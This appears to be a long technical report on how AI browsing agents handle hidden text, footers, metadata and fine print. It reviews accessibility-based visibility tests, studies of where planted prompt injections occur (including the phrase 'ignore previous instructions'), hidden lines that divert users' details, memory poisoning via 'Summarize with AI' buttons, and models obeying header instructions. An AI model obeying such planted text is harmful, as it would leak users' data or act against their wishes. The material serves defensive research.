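| The test flags text that is | Honest text that it also flags | Does the text stay in the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Not displayed, or made invisible by the page's code | Collapsed panels, closed menus | Only if a label refers to it |
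| In a box no more than 1 pixel wide or high | Screen-reader text | Yes |
| Clipped or masked | Screen-reader text | Yes |
| In type no larger than 1 pixel | Very little | Yes |
| Fully transparent | Sections that fade in as the visitor scrolls | Yes |
| Far off the screen, at a large negative offset | Skip links, screen-reader text | Yes |
| Outside the browser window | Possibly everything below the first screenful | Yes |
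| Covered by another element, or layered behind the page | A page under a cookie banner | Yes |
| Below a contrast of 4.5 to 1 | Grey footers, pale captions | Yes |

Software that applies these tests must check every element that contains a passage, as well as the passage itself. If a developer makes a whole panel transparent, each paragraph inside it is still marked as opaque, so checking only the paragraph would miss that the text is hidden.

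To check whether an element is covered, software queries the browser for the top element at a given point. Online shops often stretch an invisible link over a whole product card, so that a click anywhere on the card opens the product. The browser then returns the link as the top element, and a simple test wrongly marks the product's name and price as hidden.

#### Contrast

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible pages, define the contrast between two colours as

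(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. To calculate it, divide the red, green and blue values by 255. Convert each result c with ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, which applies to all but the darkest values. Then add 0.2126 of the red, 0.7152 of the green and 0.0722 of the blue.

Web designers often set footers in the grey #777777, whose red, green and blue values are all 119. Dividing 119 by 255 gives 0.467, which converts to 0.1845. Because the three weights add up to 1, the grey's luminance is also 0.1845. Its contrast against a white background is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48.

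WCAG requires a contrast ratio of 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text, so this grey narrowly fails. The table compares it with other colours on white.

| Text colour | Contrast with white |
|---|---|
| Black, #000000 | 21 |
| Grey, #767676 | 4.54 |
| Grey, #777777 | 4.48 |
| Light grey, #AAAAAA | 2.32 |
| Very pale grey, #EEEEEE | 1.16 |
| White, #FFFFFF | 1 |

Khodayari and colleagues count text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 as non-visible. Their test would therefore count the first grey as visible and the second as hidden, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart. WCAG set the threshold so that people with poor eyesight can read comfortably, and text well below it can still be clearly visible to most visitors.

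Much honest text has low contrast. WebAIM's 2026 survey found low-contrast text on 83.9% of home pages, according to Digital Accessibility Centre's *GAAD at the DAC 2026* (2026). The 2025 survey found it on 79.1%, with an average of 29.6 instances per page. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) reports that about four in ten colour pairings on 240 leading sites fell below the contrast thresholds. An agent that treated all low-contrast text as concealed would find concealed text on most of the pages it opened.

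The threshold does less harm in the survey itself, because Khodayari and colleagues applied it only to passages they had already confirmed as instructions to AI systems. It could lead them to overcount hidden instructions, but not to mistake an ordinary footer for an attack. Low contrast was the most common form of concealment they recorded. It often occurred together with tiny type and covering elements, so many of those passages were probably invisible by any standard.

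An agent builder who wants to detect concealment needs a contrast threshold much closer to 1. A cut-off of 1.5 would catch white and very pale grey text on a white page and leave the light grey alone. The test also has to use the background the reader actually sees. If white text sits on a dark photograph, software that reads only the declared background colour may compare white with white and report a contrast of 1. Sampling the colours in a screenshot avoids this mistake.

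#### Text that a reader reaches by scrolling

Khodayari and colleagues test separately for text positioned at a large negative offset and for text outside the window. Visitors can't normally scroll above or to the left of where a page begins, so they can't reach text placed far in those directions. But they routinely scroll down to text below the window.

The second test appears to count both kinds. The researchers loaded each page, waited 30 seconds, located the instruction and compared its position with the window. They don't mention scrolling. Without scrolling, any sentence below the first screen would fail, including an ordinary footer on a page of normal length. The test flagged 1,802 of the 2,703 instructions they classed as concealed by rendering. Some of these may have been visible further down the page, although others will also have failed another test.

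The same procedure could affect the finding that 69% of visible instructions were at the top left of the page and hardly any were in footers. A test that excludes everything below the window would produce some of that pattern on its own.

Software can avoid the problem by scrolling to each passage before measuring it. If the passage then appears in the window, a visitor could have reached it too. The covering test needs the same step, because a browser returns no element for a point outside the window.

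### How well sites use the markup

In HTTP Archive's survey, 47% of sites mark their main content, 71% mark their menus and 68% mark their footers. WebAIM found at least one landmark on 80.5% of home pages but a main landmark on only 42.6%. Even pages with landmarks often have some content outside them. WCAG Repair, which sells accessibility services, scanned 2.6 million sites and reports content outside any landmark on 58.5% of them.

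An agent that reads only the main landmark would find no such landmark on about half of the web, and on many other sites it would miss text that the developer didn't assign to a landmark. It needs a fallback, such as an extractor that guesses the main content from the text. A missing landmark shouldn't count against a passage, because it usually reflects the developer's habits.

Alt text is often missing or uninformative. HTTP Archive found that 13–14% of images have no alt attribute and 30% have an empty one. About half of all images have alt text that is empty or shorter than ten characters, and about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as ".jpg", which suggests that software filled them in. WebAIM judged 13.4% of the alt texts on home pages questionable or repetitive, with entries such as "image" or "blank". An agent will therefore often have to look at a picture to learn what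 it contains.

W3C's method for computing accessible names sets no maximum length, but only about 1% of images have alt text as long as 100 characters. A whole paragraph in an alt or aria-label attribute is therefore unusual enough for screening software to examine more closely, though the most conscientious sites also write long descriptions of charts and maps.

Shopping agents face some of the worst markup. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, shopping sites averaged 71.2 detectable accessibility errors per home page, the most of any category and about 40% more than the overall average. Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, propose a common format for passing accessibility trees to agents, but they acknowledge that the format would not supply missing names for buttons and images. They also mention an agent that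 cuts the tree off at a fixed number of tokens. If such an agent keeps the beginning of the tree, it loses the footer first.

### Labels that an attacker can write

The page's author writes all of this markup, and browsers don't check whether it is accurate. A hostile author can put an instruction in the main element, give an advertisement the role of main content, or hide a command in an element with the class "sr-only". Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in alt attributes and in the custom attributes that sites use to store data. In most of the cases they collected, the site's operator had planted the instruction and so also controlled the markup around it.

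Markup is more dependable when the site's owner is honest and a stranger supplies the hostile text. A site that accepts reviews normally strips out any HTML that reviewers type, so each review stays in the container the site built for it, and the theatre's markup can reliably show where the reviews begin and end. If the site doesn't strip out the HTML, a reviewer can write markup as freely as the owner, and those boundaries are no longer reliable. Reviewers normally can't make text white, so whoever wrote the theatre's hostile line probably had some access to the page's code, perhaps through an advertisement or a plug-in.

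The roles and names in the accessibility tree don't prevent attacks either. In *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) added text to the HTML of real websites and hijacked an agent that read the sites' accessibility trees, making it give away login details and click on advertisements. The success rates may not carry over to current models, because the agent used Llama-3.1, an old open model, and the researchers found their wording with an automated search that uses access to a model's internals. But the attack showed that text can pass from a page's HTML into the tree and still work as an instruction, even though the tree gives every element a role.

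Browser measurements are harder to fake than markup. An author can label any passage as main content by changing a tag, but generally has to display a passage as large, dark and uncovered for the browser to measure it that way, and a visitor might then notice it and complain. Software can also use measurements to identify some regions. For example, a full-width block at the end of the document that recurs on the site's other pages is probably a footer, whatever its tag.

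Measuring visibility takes the extra work of rendering each page, and it can still miss hostile text. A site can show automated browsers a different page, or change the text after the check. Khodayari and colleagues saw that about a third of the instructions they had found in HTML elements were gone on a later visit. Some owners might have removed them, while others might have been hiding them from automated browsers, so the researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser window and checked by hand. A custom font can also draw letters that differ from the characters in the source, which only a comparison with a screenshot would reveal. Most importantly, a hostile sentence in plain black type passes every visibility test.

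Markup such as the `small` element or a link to a particular button also gives a better idea of what a passage is for than the browser's measurements, which show only that the text is small, grey and at the foot of the page. A builder can therefore record both kinds of label for each passage. If the theatre's page sets its footer in the grey #777777, the labels might look like this:

| Passage | Label from the site's markup | Label from the browser's measurements |
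|---|---|---|
| Booking fee | Footer | Visible after scrolling, contrast 4.48 |
| Seat confirmation | Description of the Confirm button | Hidden, in a clipped box 1 pixel wide |
| Wheelchair places | Ordinary paragraph | Visible |
| Request about summaries | None, because it is in the HTTP header | None |
| Diversion of details | Ordinary paragraph | Hidden, contrast 1 |
| Group bookings | Small print | Visible in small type |

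Visibility measurements alone don't distinguish the seat instructions from the hostile line, because a sighted visitor can't read either. The markup does, because the theatre used aria-describedby to attach the seat instructions to a button, and the hostile line isn't attached to anything. But an attacker who can edit the page's code could add that attribute too, and the hostile line would then become the button's description.

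## Where planted instructions are found

Labels from the markup and the browser help an agent spot attacks only if attacks carry some labels more often than honest text does. Two large studies from 2026 recorded where planted instructions were placed, and their results were almost opposite. In one, about 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors, while in the other, about 90% were in paragraphs, comments, shared documents and other places that people read. Their only shared finding was that footers contain very few planted instructions.

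### A phrase search of a public crawl

Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", by taking some from earlier research and swapping in other verbs and nouns to produce the rest. They then searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a named server, such as www.example.com). They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for servers and so find some that no web page links to.

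The search produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, inspected representative pages and checked the unresolved cases one by one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header as an injection, because such a phrase does not belong in a standard header. That is probably right in nearly all cases, but it means they screened only the matches found elsewhere. The reviewers confirmed 15,387 instructions in total.

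| Location | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Elements in the body of the page | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% |
| Metadata, including page titles | 221 | 1% |

Most of the structured data was JSON-LD. An agent that reads JSON-LD to recover a missing price will also read any instructions planted in it.

Only the 4,608 instructions in page elements could have been visible. When the researchers checked those pages in January 2026, they classed 2,703 of the instructions as concealed and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and the pages with the remaining 86 would not load. The concealed instructions and the 10,779 in machine-only places make up the roughly 87% that were invisible. The researchers could not check most of the other 13%. Of all the instructions they could classify, 98% were invisible.

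Sidebars and footers each held at most 1.3% of the 236 visible instructions, or about three each. These low counts are only weak evidence that attackers avoid footers, because the visibility test may have counted anything below the first screen as hidden.

The totals also depend heavily on a few sites and wordings. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions into 363 templates and found that 54 covered 95% of cases. One template, a request for a story on a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. The X-LLM header has almost the same count, 1,022 instructions on 1,017 hosts, so most of those headers probably contain the repeat instruction.

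Most of the hosts that sent instructions in headers came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that the researchers had queried specifically for injection phrases. In the combined collection, 1,640 hosts sent instructions in headers. At least 1,355 of them must have come from the search engines, because the instructions from Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts. Headers held 45% of the instructions from Common Crawl and 75% of those from Censys and Shodan.

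### Pages that a browser agent had opened

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started from pages that a working browser agent had read for its users. Several of them work at the AI company Perplexity. They wanted a benchmark for software that detects injections, and built it in seven steps:

1. They collected pages that the agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns, for a total of 1,152,315.
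2. They removed duplicates, which left 1,092,957 pages, and masked personal information.
3. Three language models each judged every page twice, looking for an instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task. A page needed four of the six votes, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) received them.
4. Another model rewrote the text around each injection, replacing real names and private details but keeping the layout and the facts that the user's task required. After checks, 48,092 pages remained.
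5. The researchers put the original injection, word for word, into the rewritten page. They kept a copy without it as a control.
6. They converted each page to Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot, and checked that the injection appeared in all of these as well as in the HTML. If it didn't, they moved it to another part of the page and tried again. They dropped a pair after three failures, which left 33,561.
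7. Final checks on privacy and page quality left 32,187 pairs.

The researchers added 6,488 pairs with injections from BrowseSafe, an earlier benchmark of synthetic attacks, for a total of 38,675.

The pairing addresses a common weakness in such benchmarks. If the hostile pages come from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, a detector can score well by recognising forums. With BrowseSafe++, the detector has to distinguish two pages that differ only in the injection.

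The benchmark uses 18 labels for placement. The table combines the less common ones.

| Location | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | 11,105 | 28.7% |
| User-generated block | 9,960 | 25.8% |
| Body of a shared document | 8,432 | 21.8% |
| Body of an email or message | 3,654 | 9.4% |
| Material on a code-hosting site | 1,650 | 4.3% |
| Data and semantic attributes | 1,100 | 2.8% |
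| Structured data | 700 | 1.8% |
| Hidden text | 586 | 1.5% |
| Hidden form field | 486 | 1.3% |
| HTML comment | 246 | 0.6% |
| Footer | 211 | 0.5% |
| Alt text or ARIA | 136 | 0.4% |
| Five other places, such as tables and lists | 409 | 1.1% |

User-generated blocks, shared documents and messages account for 57% of these pages, and people other than the site's owner can usually write in all three. In the Common Crawl results, by contrast, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the instructions to the site's operator, 17.6% to outside contributors such as employers posting job adverts, and only 1.8% to users' comments and posts.

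Neither collection covers shopping well. Chen and colleagues have 1,361 pairs from marketplaces and 183 from checkout pages, and most of the checkout pairs contain synthetic attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates of planted instructions on shopping and job sites than on banking and air-travel sites, but they don't report where on a shop's pages the instructions were.

### Why the counts disagree

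The two groups looked at different material. Common Crawl gathers public pages, so it contains no private email and few shared documents, and these two categories make up 31% of BrowseSafe++. BrowseSafe++, in turn, could not include headers because all four of its page forms come from the HTML.

The results still conflict when headers are excluded. Of the other 7,500 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 5,595 were invisible and 236 were visible.

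The sixth step in building BrowseSafe++ probably matters more. An instruction in an HTML comment cannot appear in a screenshot, so it should have failed that step's check, and the researchers would then have moved it into view or dropped it. Yet 246 pairs are still labeled "HTML comment". The label may give the injection's original location rather than its final one, but Chen and colleagues do not say which.

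Hidden and machine-only places account for 3,254 pages, or 8.4% of the benchmark. The sixth step removed 14,882 entries, including some from BrowseSafe. If the labels record each instruction's original place and every removed injection was hidden, the hidden share before that step would have been about a third. If the labels record the final place, the original share could have been much higher, because a hidden instruction that the researchers moved into a paragraph would be labeled as paragraph text.

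The placement totals combine synthetic and real attacks, and synthetic ones may also account for many of the 3,254. BrowseSafe's policy for detectors lists comments, data attributes, hidden elements, form fields and semantic attributes as hiding places, and these closely match the benchmark's rarer labels.

The search methods favoured different kinds of attack. A phrase list is good at finding blunt commands such as "ignore previous", but only 4,180 attacks (11%) in BrowseSafe++ are of that type. More than twice as many try to give the model a new role, and 5,199 offer it a supposedly available tool. The phrase list included some wordings about roles, but it probably missed many attacks of both kinds.

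The votes of three models could err in the opposite direction, by counting text as an attack when nobody meant it as one. For example, a shared document might contain a prompt that its owner wrote for another AI tool, and it would look like an attempt to give the agent a new role. Chen and colleagues report human checks of about a tenth of the rewritten pages, but none of the votes.

Repetition also inflates the counts from Khodayari and colleagues, who included every copy. A site that sent the same header with a thousand pages added a thousand instructions to their total. Chen and colleagues removed duplicate pages, and the real attacks in their data include at least 30,552 distinct texts.

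Neither study therefore gives the true share of attacks in each region. Measuring that share would require a random sample of the pages that agents open, with the headers included and each instruction's position recorded before anyone edits the page. A builder would also need to know how much legitimate text each region contains. If footers held 0.5% of attacks and 5% of all sentences, a sentence in a footer would be a tenth as likely to be part of an attack as the average sentence.

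Such figures would also go out of date. Chen and colleagues counted 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025. By late September 2026 they had seen 614, with new ones in every quarter.

### Reports of particular attacks

Google scanned several monthly versions of Common Crawl for its 2026 sweep. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the document around it, and reviewed the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers or security articles that quoted an injection.

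The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't count cases by position on the page. Some injections tried to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought they were unlikely to work and that most came from individuals running experiments or pranks. One site that wanted to keep AI systems away directed them to a page that never finishes loading.

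The security company Zscaler has documented more purposeful attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, one campaign used fake software documentation for a payment scam, and another impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and used CSS to hide instructions from human visitors. An agent that discarded hidden text would have avoided those instructions but would still have been reading a fraudulent site, where the main text deserves no more trust than the hidden text because the attacker controls both.

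Prominent parts of a page can also contain injections. Search Engine Journal reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding injections in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies wanted to get themselves into the memory of users' AI assistants.

The best evidence on headers comes from Andrews (2026), *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. Andrews searched 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection, for headers addressed to AI systems. Of the 7,959 sites that sent such a header, 7,271 pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks.

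This is far fewer than the 1,640 hosts that Khodayari and colleagues recorded, but most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan. Few sites in Common Crawl seem to send injections in headers. A site that does can repeat them on every page, which would explain why headers still held 45% of the instructions found in Common Crawl.

Andrews also shows why a header's name is a poor warning sign. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched the study's AI keywords but were not messages to AI systems, and a detector that checked only header names would have flagged 910 of them.

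In a small test, three Claude models found instructions in headers and did not act on them by default. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed the header instructions in seven of nine runs. The user had given authority to text they could not see and probably didn't have in mind.

### How much hiding changes the odds

Whether hiding is a useful warning sign depends partly on how rare attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 1,000 such pages a day would encounter one about every four months. The true rate must be higher, because the phrase list misses some attacks.

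Bayes' rule gives the effect of a warning sign on the odds that a page contains an attack:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of attack pages with the sign ÷ share of harmless pages with the sign)

Suppose 87% of attack pages and half of harmless pages contain hidden text. The second figure is only an illustration, but skip links, collapsed panels and screen-reader text make it plausible. Finding hidden text on a page then multiplies the odds that the page is an attack by 0.87 ÷ 0.5 = 1.74, from 1:124,000 to about 1:71,000. If an agent raised an alarm at every page with hidden text, almost all of its alarms would be false.

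The table adds two more signs. Each row's shares apply only to pages that already have the signs in the rows above it, so that the calculation doesn't count the same evidence twice.

| Sign | Share of attack pages | Share of harmless pages | Odds multiplied by | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 124,000 |
| The page contains hidden text | 87% | 50% | 1.74 | 1 to 71,000 |
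| The hidden text addresses AI systems | 90% | 1 in 300 | 270 | 1 to 264 |
| It asks for an action unrelated to the page | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 3 to 1 |

The shares in the last two rows are assumptions too. The figure of 1 in 300 matches the one relevant measurement, in which 30 of the 7,959 sites in Andrews's study sent injection attempts. The headers in that study were all invisible and addressed to AI systems, and the odds of an attack were still only 1 to 264. The match is rough because Andrews counted sites rather than pages.

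The request for an unrelated action makes an attack more likely than not. At odds of 3 to 1, the probability of an attack is 75%. This result depends heavily on the last assumption. If one in 100 harmless messages to AI systems asked for something unrelated, instead of one in 1,000, the probability would be about 23%. That could justify asking the user before acting, but probably not blocking the page.

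The factor for hiding is also uncertain, but it isn't large under any reasonable assumptions. The figure of 1.74 doesn't account for pages with a visible attack that also contain harmless hidden text, such as a skip link. Including that possibility raises the factor to 1.87. With the proportions in BrowseSafe++, where 8.4% of attacks were in hidden or machine-only places, the factor would be 1.08, and the agent could infer almost nothing from the fact that text was hidden.

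Judging single passages instead of whole pages doesn't help much. If only 5% of harmless passages were hidden, finding that a passage was hidden would multiply the odds that it was planted by about 17. But if each page had 200 passages, those odds would start at about 1 to 25 million and rise only to about 1 to 1.4 million.

The starting odds matter more than any of these adjustments, and they depend on what the agent reads. Search Engine Journal mentions a study of 196,682 résumés in which about 1% contained hidden injections. An agent that screens job applicants therefore starts from odds of about 1 to 99 that a résumé contains one. If the same multipliers held for résumés, finding hidden text addressed to AI systems would raise the odds to roughly 5 to 1 in favour of an attack, before the agent considered what the text asked for.

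On the theatre's page, the seat instructions have only the first sign. They are hidden, but they tell a customer how to book. The header about summaries has the first two, because it is invisible and addresses AI systems, but its request concerns the page itself. The white text below the reviews has all three, since an agent buying a ticket has no reason to send the user's details to an outside address.

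## What legitimate text sits in footers, metadata and fine print

Attacks are so rare that almost all text in footers, metadata and small print is there for an honest reason. This text serves four purposes, and an agent that skips it loses something different in each case.

| Job | Example on the theatre's page | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| States a fact that changes the answer | Booking fee | The agent expects to pay £80 for tickets that cost £86, over the user's £85 limit |
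| Helps a visitor operate the page | Seat confirmation | Another buyer takes the seats |
| Sets a condition that the buyer accepts | Rule for parties of ten or more | The theatre can void a large party's booking |
| Tells automated visitors what the owner wants (a site directive) | Request about summaries | None for the purchase, but the agent may reuse the page against the owner's wishes |

### Facts that change the answer

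A correction in a note can matter as much as a fee or an exclusion. In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) reported that 25.2% of leading websites blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI. Four days later, a note near the top of the page corrected the figure to 16.8%, because AnswerIndex had wrongly counted 715 sites that refused to show their crawler rules as blocking every crawler. The report's data file did not change, so an agent that downloaded it and repeated the original calculation without reading the note could arrive at the withdrawn figure.

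Machine-only text also contains such facts. A company can announce that it is retiring an API in two standard HTTP headers. The Deprecation header gives the date from which the company discourages use of the API, and the Sunset header gives the date on which it expects to switch the API off. A coding agent that never receives headers might build a program on an API that is due to shut down in a month. Shops can also record in JSON-LD that a price expires on Friday or that an item is out of stock.

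College admissions show how scattered these facts can be. Some colleges accept self-reported test scores, while others require official reports. Liu and colleagues, who built EZCollegeApp, note that colleges often spread such rules over several pages or put them in long FAQs. Applicants usually can't correct an application after submitting it.

### Help with operating the page

Much of the help on a page sits in attributes. In an example from the HTML standard, the tooltip on a form field explains that a part number is a digit followed by three capital letters. An agent that works from screenshots would not see the tooltip unless it moved the pointer over the field. W3C's model date picker includes a note that the cursor keys move between dates, which could help an agent that keeps missing small calendar cells, as Vardanyan's did.

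Some help text only becomes relevant partway through a task. Liu and colleagues describe application forms that hide the Social Security number field and show a visa type field when an applicant is not a US citizen. An agent has to reread such a form after each answer, since its first reading may not have included the new field or its instructions.

The theatre's footnote about booking wheelchair places by telephone is also operating help.

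### Conditions that the user accepts

Suppose the user wants twelve seats instead of two, and the theatre's terms let it cancel online bookings by parties of ten or more. An agent that skipped the small print might place two orders of six, pay £516 for the twelve £43 tickets and report success. The theatre could then cancel both orders, and twelve seats might no longer be available by the time the refund arrived.

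British consumers can normally cancel an online order within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover tickets for theatre or other leisure events on a fixed date. If the user falls ill, any refund depends on the theatre's own terms, which may be behind a link in the footer.

A renewal clause can commit a buyer to charges that exceed the original price. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to disclose the material terms of an automatic renewal clearly and conspicuously before taking billing details. An agent that goes straight to the payment form can miss that disclosure even when the seller has obeyed the law.

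### When the law discounts inconspicuous terms

Lawmakers have tried to move some of this text out of the fine print. Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose pricing rules took effect in April 2025, a trader that advertises a price must include every fee the buyer can't avoid. The theatre would therefore probably break the law if it advertised seats at £40 and disclosed the other £3 only in the footer. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar rule for live-event tickets and short-term lodging, in force since May 2025. These rules should make hidden fees rarer, but an agent still has to read the footers of traders that ignore them. In November 2025, Britain's competition authority opened cases against eight companies over their online pricing, including the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo.

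For other terms, American courts look at how the site presented them. Lawyers call terms "browsewrap" when they sit behind a link and the site's owner claims that visitors accept them simply by using the site. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller had cancelled a customer's order for two discounted tablets. The customer sued, and Barnes & Noble pointed to an arbitration clause in its terms of use. A link to those terms appeared at the bottom of every page, and during checkout it was close to the button the customer had to press. The federal appeals court for the western states still refused to enforce the clause, because nothing had prompted the customer to read or agree to the terms.

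In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the same court set out a two-part test for cases where the customer has no actual knowledge of the terms. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the customer must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The notice in that case failed partly because it was in tiny grey type. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the court rejected a notice that linked acceptance to "signing up" when the button beside it read "Continue". Sellers do win when the layout is clear, as in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), where the appeals court in New York enforced terms linked directly below the registration button on an uncluttered screen.

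English courts also ask whether the seller gave reasonable notice, and they require more notice for onerous or unusual terms. Clicking to accept is usually enough for ordinary terms, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a dispute over a lottery game. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term doesn't bind consumers even if they agreed to it.

A term that a court would refuse to enforce can still affect the user. The theatre might cancel the twelve tickets under a badly displayed rule, and a successful challenge months later would come too late for Saturday's performance.

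### When software has read the terms

In the notice cases, courts assumed a human customer looking at a screen. An agent that reads HTML receives the grey footer as clearly as the headline, which raises the question of whether the user has had notice of it.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no individual reviewed its actions or the resulting terms. Federal law is similar, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. A user therefore can't get out of a purchase merely because an agent made it.

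These statutes don't settle which terms the contract contains. The uniform act leaves that to ordinary contract law, where the answer depends on notice and assent. An employee's knowledge normally counts as the employer's, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as legal agents. On that view, a user doesn't automatically count as knowing a sentence because it was in the model's input.

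An older case, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), gives sellers some support. Verio used software to query a database of website owners every day, and each reply came with conditions on using the data. Verio argued that it had never agreed to the conditions, but the court held that they applied because Verio kept querying the database with full knowledge of them. However, Verio's staff admitted that they knew the conditions, so the ruling doesn't show what happens when only the software has received them.

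No appellate court seems to have decided that point for AI agents. The nearest recent dispute, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is about access to computers. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. Perplexity appealed. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a company that Amazon had expressly told to stay out, so it gives little guidance on a footer that a user never saw. The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) has rules for attributing a system's actions to the person who uses it, but it has no legal force until a legislature adopts it.

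An agent that shows the user an important term before paying avoids much of this uncertainty. Doing so also gives the seller better evidence that the user knew about the term, but letting the user make an informed decision justifies that disadvantage.

### Requests to crawlers

Site directives are the one kind of legitimate text that owners write specifically for software. The oldest form is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, traces the practice to 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version called RFC 9309 in 2022. The theatre's file might contain these lines:

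```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/access
```

A crawler looks for a group of rules with its own name and uses the group marked with an asterisk if it finds none. It then compares the address it wants with the rules in that group and follows the longest one that matches. GPTBot may fetch nothing here. Other crawlers may fetch the whole site except the booking pages, though they may still fetch the booking page on access for disabled visitors.

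If a crawler requests robots.txt and the server returns an error in the 400 range, such as "not found" or "forbidden", the crawler may treat the site as unrestricted. AnswerIndex overlooked this rule and had to correct its figures. If the error is in the 500 range, which signals a server fault, the crawler must stay away for the time being. RFC 9309 describes the file's rules as requests, and they don't block access.

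Many site owners distinguish between AI uses. Of the 6,368 leading sites whose files AnswerIndex could read, 16.8% blocked GPTBot but only 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search.

A robots meta tag sits in a page's metadata and applies only to that page. Its values include "noindex", which keeps the page out of search results, and "nosnippet", which stops search engines from quoting it. The X-Robots-Tag header carries the same values and also works for non-HTML files, such as PDFs. Google also supports a data-nosnippet attribute, which lets an owner exclude a single passage from quotation. A crawler must fetch the page to see any of these, so it won't see a "noindex" on a page that robots.txt blocks.

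Most agents' models never see these directives. The software would have to fetch robots.txt separately and apply it before requesting the page.

### llms.txt

In September 2024, AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt, a Markdown file that gives language models a short guide to a site, with a title, a summary and annotated links to important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* explains that the file "grants nothing and blocks nothing". In a random sample of sites that Common Crawl could fetch, 11.72% had one.

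Many site owners still put rules in llms.txt. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 6.6% of the 584,107 files analysed contained language about usage, rights or licensing, some of it in prose and some imitating robots.txt. Southern (2026), in *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*, notes that a restriction on crawlers in llms.txt has no effect by itself, because Common Crawl's own crawler follows robots.txt.

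The files are more useful for helping agents operate a site. About 45% mention the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call outside services, and nearly all of those also give an address where an agent can connect. Common Crawl's researchers sorted 87,941 English files that did not come from templates by topic, and the largest group, at 14%, covered checkout and payment by agents. A shopping agent might find a more reliable way to check out in these files than through the seat map.

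Curated guides are rare, however. Software generated 68.3% of the files from templates, and 2.5% advertise the web address itself for sale. Few AI systems seem to look for the file either. *97% Of llms.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) covers 137,000 sites studied by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. Retrieval bots, which fetch pages for AI answers, made only 1% of the requests for the file.

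### Preferences about use in late 2026

RFC 9309 has no way to permit fetching a page while refusing one use of it. An owner can block GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot, but this works only when a company gives each use its own crawler and the owner knows the names. An IETF working group called AI Preferences has been developing a more general method since early 2025. A Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), describes the proposal as it stood in October 2026. The proposal separates training, input to AI answers and search, and would let an owner state a preference for each in robots.txt or an HTTP header. A line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` would refuse training alone. It was still a draft, and compliance would be voluntary.

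Four large companies have backed a simpler scheme. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposes writing an ordinary robots.txt group for a purpose instead of for a named crawler. The file would need no new grammar. A site owner who wanted to refuse training would write one group, and every participating company would apply it to its own crawlers.

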